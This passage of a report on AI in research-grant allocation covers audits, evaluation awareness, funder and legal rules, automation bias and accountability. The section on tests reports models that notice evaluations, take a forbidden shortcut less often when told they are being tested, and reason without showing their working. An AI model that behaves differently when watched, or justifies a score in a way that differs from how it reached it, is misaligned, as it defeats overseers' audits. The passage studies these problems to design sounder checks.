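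Outside audits are also difficult because proposals are confidential. Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI* reports that UKRI has begun to give researchers access to data on up to 2,000 proposals. Thorne and colleagues relied on volunteers at their own university, which is partly why they had only six proposals. To protect the applicants' ideas, they ran the models on machines with no outside connection and never let an annotator see all the sections of one proposal. The second precaution meant that no annotator could judge whether a project's parts fitted together.

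Some checks don't require outsiders to read applicants' proposals. Outsiders could write their own test proposals and ask the funder to run them through the live system. Funders could also publish counts, such as how many rejections they audited and how many of those proposals their reviewers would have funded.

### When a model suspects a test

A test is informative only if the AI treats it like ordinary work, and this is becoming less certain. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tested leading models before their release and found that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they had expected. In 96% of runs of one of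 the tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026).

A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave normally, but a small experiment in the blog post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) suggests that the suspicion can change its behavior. In a task that tempted models to take a forbidden shortcut, Claude Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark reduced this to 7%. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers only one task.

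Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company gave little indication of the effect's size or direction.

None of these experiments involved scoring grant proposals, where a model has less obvious reason to behave differently when tested. But a proposal with its key staff deleted looks artificial, and a model that recognised it as a test might read it more carefully than the 300th real application. A funder can measure this effect by having the model score the same proposals with and without a line in the instructions that describes the exercise as a test. It can also mix altered proposals into ordinary batches and remove any hint from a shadow run's instructions that the scores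 don't count. Audit samples and random awards are safer still if the funder draws them after the AI has finished scoring, because nothing in the model's input can then reveal which judgements will be checked.

Auditors should also be careful with the reasons a model gives for its scores. According to 凤凰网's account of the AISI tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing down any working, including some that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about six minutes for earlier models. A model that can do this much reasoning without writing it down could reach a score in one way and justify it in another. Auditors can get better evidence of what the model responded to by changing the proposal and seeing how the score changes.

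## Who answers for the decision, and does human oversight work?

An audit can reveal that an AI allocator makes mistakes, but somebody still has to answer for them. Nearly all funders promise that a person will. However, most of their rules cover reviewers' use of AI rather than the funder's own.

### What funders allow in late 2026

The European Research Council (ERC), which funds basic research for the EU, forbids reviewers to delegate any part of the evaluation. Under its *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026), reviewers may not ask an AI system to write a first draft of a review, even if they plan to rewrite it, or to check a finished review for important omissions. They also may not read an AI summary in place of the proposal, even if the model runs on their own computer and sends the text to nobody, because the ERC considers understanding the whole proposal a core part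 of the job. They may use AI to look up a topic, polish their English or, on a secure system, turn their own bullet points into paragraphs.

The ERC's other reason is confidentiality, which is the main reason American funders give. NIH's *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* (2023) bars reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques, because nobody can guarantee where a tool will send or store the text. NIH (2026) repeated the ban in May. The National Science Foundation's rule is narrower. NSF's *Notice to Research Community* (2023) forbids reviewers to upload proposals to AI tools that the agency hasn't approved. It had approved none at the time, according to Taylor (2023), in *NSF Restricts Use of AI in Grant Proposal Reviews*, but it could approve some without changing the rule. Stone (2026), in *NSF Leadership in a New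 Golden Age of Science*, announced review experiments for the agency, including golden tickets and distributed review. Newer American rules may be harder to find, because an executive order now has federal agencies write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", according to NIH's *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

The Australian Research Council (ARC) has relaxed its ban on reviewers using AI. In 2023 academics alleged that some of its reviewers were using ChatGPT, and iTnews' *ChatGPT used in peer reviews of Australian Research Council grant applications* reported complaints of a "generic regurgitation" of the application. The ARC then banned all use of AI in reviewing. Since 28 April 2026, it has let reviewers use AI for grammar, spelling, formatting and readability, but not to help them form an opinion (ARC, 2026). The ARC asks reviewers about their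 use of AI and discards any review it suspects of breaking the rules. It still depends heavily on reviewers' honesty, because a review that AI drafted can look much like one that AI only polished.

The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), which belongs to the same US government department as the NIH, is piloting LLMs to organise and summarise the short outlines that teams submit first, a use of AI that the ERC forbids. *Use of AI tools in IGoR proposal reviews* describes the pilot, and *Use of AI tools in ADVOCATE proposal reviews* announces the same for a programme on heart disease. The agency expects a lot of interest and wants its reviewers to work faster and more consistently. It uses secure tools and promises that human experts "will remain responsible for all evaluation and decisions".

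After the outline stage, ARPA-H tells each IGoR team whether it encourages or discourages a full proposal. Discouraged teams can still submit one, but the agency strongly recommends that they don't. If a summary left out a team's best idea, the team might give up without ARPA-H recording a rejection.

UKRI rejects reviews written with AI but is itself exploring AI-assisted assessment, partly to save time. It wants to cut processing times by at least half by 2031, and Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions* (2026) reports a 90-day target for proposals on topics that applicants choose. Salmon reports that UKRI's chief executive told MPs the organisation had "gulped" when he set the target. UKRI also promises to keep human judgement central to funding decisions, which could conflict with faster processing because checking an AI system's work properly takes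 time.

Responsibility is a better argument than confidentiality against letting AI judge proposals, because a funder can keep proposals confidential by running a model on its own machines, as UKRI did for the study by Thelwall and colleagues. If a reviewer can't hand the task of understanding a proposal to software, it is hard to see why a funder could. One answer is that reviewers have promised their own judgement, while a funder that openly adds an AI score deceives nobody. That seems right as long as a person still makes the judgement.

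### What the law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Similar rules apply to the EU's own bodies, including the ERC.

It is unclear how much of this applies to grants. A fellowship that pays a researcher's salary probably has a significant effect on that person, but a small equipment grant may not. Most project grants also go to universities, whereas the law protects individuals.

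The meaning of "solely" is uncertain too. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a German credit agency was making an automated decision when it calculated a person's score, if lenders relied heavily on that score. By the same reasoning, an AI ranking that a panel almost always followed might count as an automated decision, even if the panel made the final decision. But the case was about credit, and a court might treat grants differently.

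Britain rewrote its version of Article 22 in 2025, and the change took effect on 5 February 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes a shift from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system that relies on safeguards. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. An organisation that makes significant decisions this way must tell people about them and let them give their side, ask for human intervention and contest the result.

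Lewis Silkin's *UK data reform becomes reality* (2026) notes that the looser regime doesn't apply to special category data, which includes health data. Funders could easily overlook this. Applicants often explain career gaps, and if one mentioned a year of cancer treatment, an AI allocator that read the application would be processing health data.

The new British law was already in force when CRANE ran its triage, in which nobody read the rejected applications. If losing a chance at up to £50,000 counts as a significant effect, CRANE had to give the rejected applicants a way to have a person review the decision. It is unclear whether that loss counts. The UK's data protection regulator began consulting on new guidance in March 2026.

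The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI systems in areas it classes as high-risk, including education and employment, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Act's list doesn't name research funding, so ordinary project grants probably fall outside these rules. But a call that selects doctoral students could count as deciding admission to education, and a fellowship that comes with a job could count as recruitment. This year's amendments to the Act include a new timetable for the high-risk rules. Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* dates their final adoption to 29 June.

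The classification matters because the Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems, and it specifically mentions the danger that overseers will rely too much on the output.

### How often do people correct a wrong recommendation?

People who use a computer aid may follow its advice when it is wrong, or miss a problem because the aid didn't flag it. This is called automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick demonstrated it in 1999 with students who monitored instruments in a simulated flight. Students without a computer aid responded to 97% of the critical events. Those with a usually reliable aid responded to only 59% of the events it failed to flag, though their instruments showed all the information they needed.

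Expertise helps but doesn't remove the problem. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms after seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the right answer.

| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 20% |
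| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| High | 82% | 46% |

Even the most experienced group, which had only five members, was wrong more than half the time after a bad suggestion. These people were trained for this task and had the evidence on the screen.

Recruitment is closer to grant review, because recruiters also judge people from written applications. In a 2022 experiment, Dell'Acqua gave 181 professional recruiters AI recommendations of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each CV and judged candidates less accurately than those with the worse AI. A funder that upgraded its model could therefore weaken human oversight of it.

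There is less evidence from research review. La Caixa's readers often overruled the software in the trial, but they missed the one flagged proposal that went on to win. King and Worthington mention a much larger deployment, in which the AAAI-26 conference on AI added one labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. To test the influence of an AI review, a funder or conference could withhold it from a random set of submissions and measure how far people's scores moved towards it in the others.

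People can also make decisions worse by overruling software that was right. If AI became better than experts at reviewing proposals, as King and Worthington found for journal articles, a human veto could lower the quality of the final ranking. Oversight improves accuracy only if people are right more often than the AI in the cases where they disagree. In triage, however, a human check can be worthwhile even if the reader is often wrong, because losing a good proposal does much more harm than reviewing a weak one.

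### Checking only what the AI passed

That check works only if people read the rejected proposals. In the earlier example of 200 proposals, software as accurate as Gemma rejected the half it ranked lowest and lost an average of 6.4 of the best 20. Even a perfect panel that saw only the remaining 100 could fund at most 13.6 of the best 20 on average, and more reviewers or a longer meeting wouldn't raise that limit. The panel would also have little reason to suspect a problem, because the proposals it saw would be better on average than the full set.

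If one person reads every rejected proposal and restores a share c of the good ones, the expected loss falls to 6.4 × (1 − c). With two independent readers, either of whom can restore a proposal, it falls to 6.4 × (1 − c)². As an illustration, the table uses the radiologists' lowest and highest rates of correcting bad suggestions as values of c.

| Chance that a reader restores a good proposal | Lost with one reader | Lost with two readers |
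|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| 20% | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| 46% | 3.5 | 1.9 |

The last column is optimistic, because two readers who know that software rejected a proposal are likely to make some of the same mistakes. Hiding the AI's verdict from them, as in an audit, should help.

Reading the rejected proposals also takes far less time than reviewing them, so lack of staff is a poor reason to let software reject proposals that nobody has read. Suppose AI rejected a tenth of the 19,082 applications that UKRI assessed in 2025–26. At 20 minutes each, one person would need about 640 hours, or 85 working days, to read them all. Three full reviews of each, at half a day per review, would have taken about 2,860 working days. Having one person read every rejected proposal would use about 3% of the time saved, and having two people do so would use about 6%.

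Summaries can hide things in the same way, so ARPA-H's promise that experts make every decision is worth much more if those experts also read the original outlines.

### What accountability could require

In *Funding by Algorithm*, the Research on Research Institute's handbook, Newman-Griffis and colleagues stress that they don't advocate automated funding decisions, "far from it". They define an AI system as the software and "the broader system of people, data and processes" around it. This definition is useful for assigning blame, because a funder can't say the model made the mistake if its own staff chose the cutoff and decided that nobody would read the rejected proposals.

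Before they start writing, applicants should know which stages use AI and whether it can reject their proposals. CRANE's warning that it "may use AI tools" was too vague to tell them this. ARPA-H did better by listing the tools' tasks on its website and disclosing their use in its call documents, though it had to update the heart disease programme's call after publishing it. ARPA-H doesn't name the models in its notices or state whether an expert reads each outline in full. Funders shouldn't disclose too much detail, however, because applicants can use it to tailor their proposals to the model.

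Rejected applicants also need reasons. An LLM's explanation may not reflect how it reached a score, so the reasons should come from someone who has read the proposal and is willing to defend them, even if they are much shorter than an LLM's would be.

An appeal is useful only if someone who hasn't seen the AI's score reassesses the proposal while there is still money to award. Separately, British applicants have been able to use a statutory system for data protection complaints since 19 June 2026, according to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*. That should help applicants if a funder has misused their data, but it shouldn't help them challenge the software's judgement of their science. Appeals can't be the main safeguard, because applicants rarely know whether their rejection was a mistake, and those with confidence and a supportive university may be more likely to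 appeal.

Somebody also has to sign off on the decision, as an official with the right authority already does at UKRI. But a signature means little unless the signer has time to consider the decision and the power to refuse it. An official who approves 100 rejections in an hour, for example, has an average of 36 seconds for each.

Finally, a funder could publish its error rates, including how many rejections people checked and how many they reversed. A low reversal rate could mean that the software is accurate or that the checkers defer to it. Only an audit in which the checkers don't know the AI's verdict can distinguish the two.

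### Do panels meet these standards?

Panels would fail several of these tests. Few funders publish how often their reviewers disagree, let alone how often they are wrong, and applicants usually don't know who reviewed their proposals. NIH applicants are also getting less explanation as the number of applications grows. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reports more than 35,000 applications for a single round, with more still to come. Most panels will discuss only 30–35% of their applications, down from about half, and applicants will get a few bullet points on the main issues instead of a written account of the discussion. Applications in the middle third can be funded without being discussed.

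Review scores also have less influence on funding than they did. Since November 2025 the NIH has told its institutes to weigh reviews alongside their priorities and budgets instead of relying on a score cutoff, according to NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026). The NIH now proposes to stop showing applicants their scores and tell them only whether their application was "Most competitive", "Competitive" or "Not Discussed", according to the Academy for Radiology & Biomedical Imaging Research's *Academy Update* (2026).

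The person with the final say may not be a scientist. Vergano (2026) reported on a plan to have political appointees approve federal research grants in *White House proposes new rules giving political appointees final say*. In September the House of Representatives passed a stopgap spending bill that temporarily blocks the rule. An applicant rejected under such a rule would know that a person had made the decision but might not know why.

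All this is a better reason to raise the standards for panels than to lower them for AI. NIH applicants still receive written critiques from three people assigned to review their application, which can show them what to fix, while CRANE at first rejected applicants without any human review. AI can also meet some of these standards more easily than a panel can. For example, a funder can rerun a disputed AI decision in minutes, which it can't do with a panel meeting.
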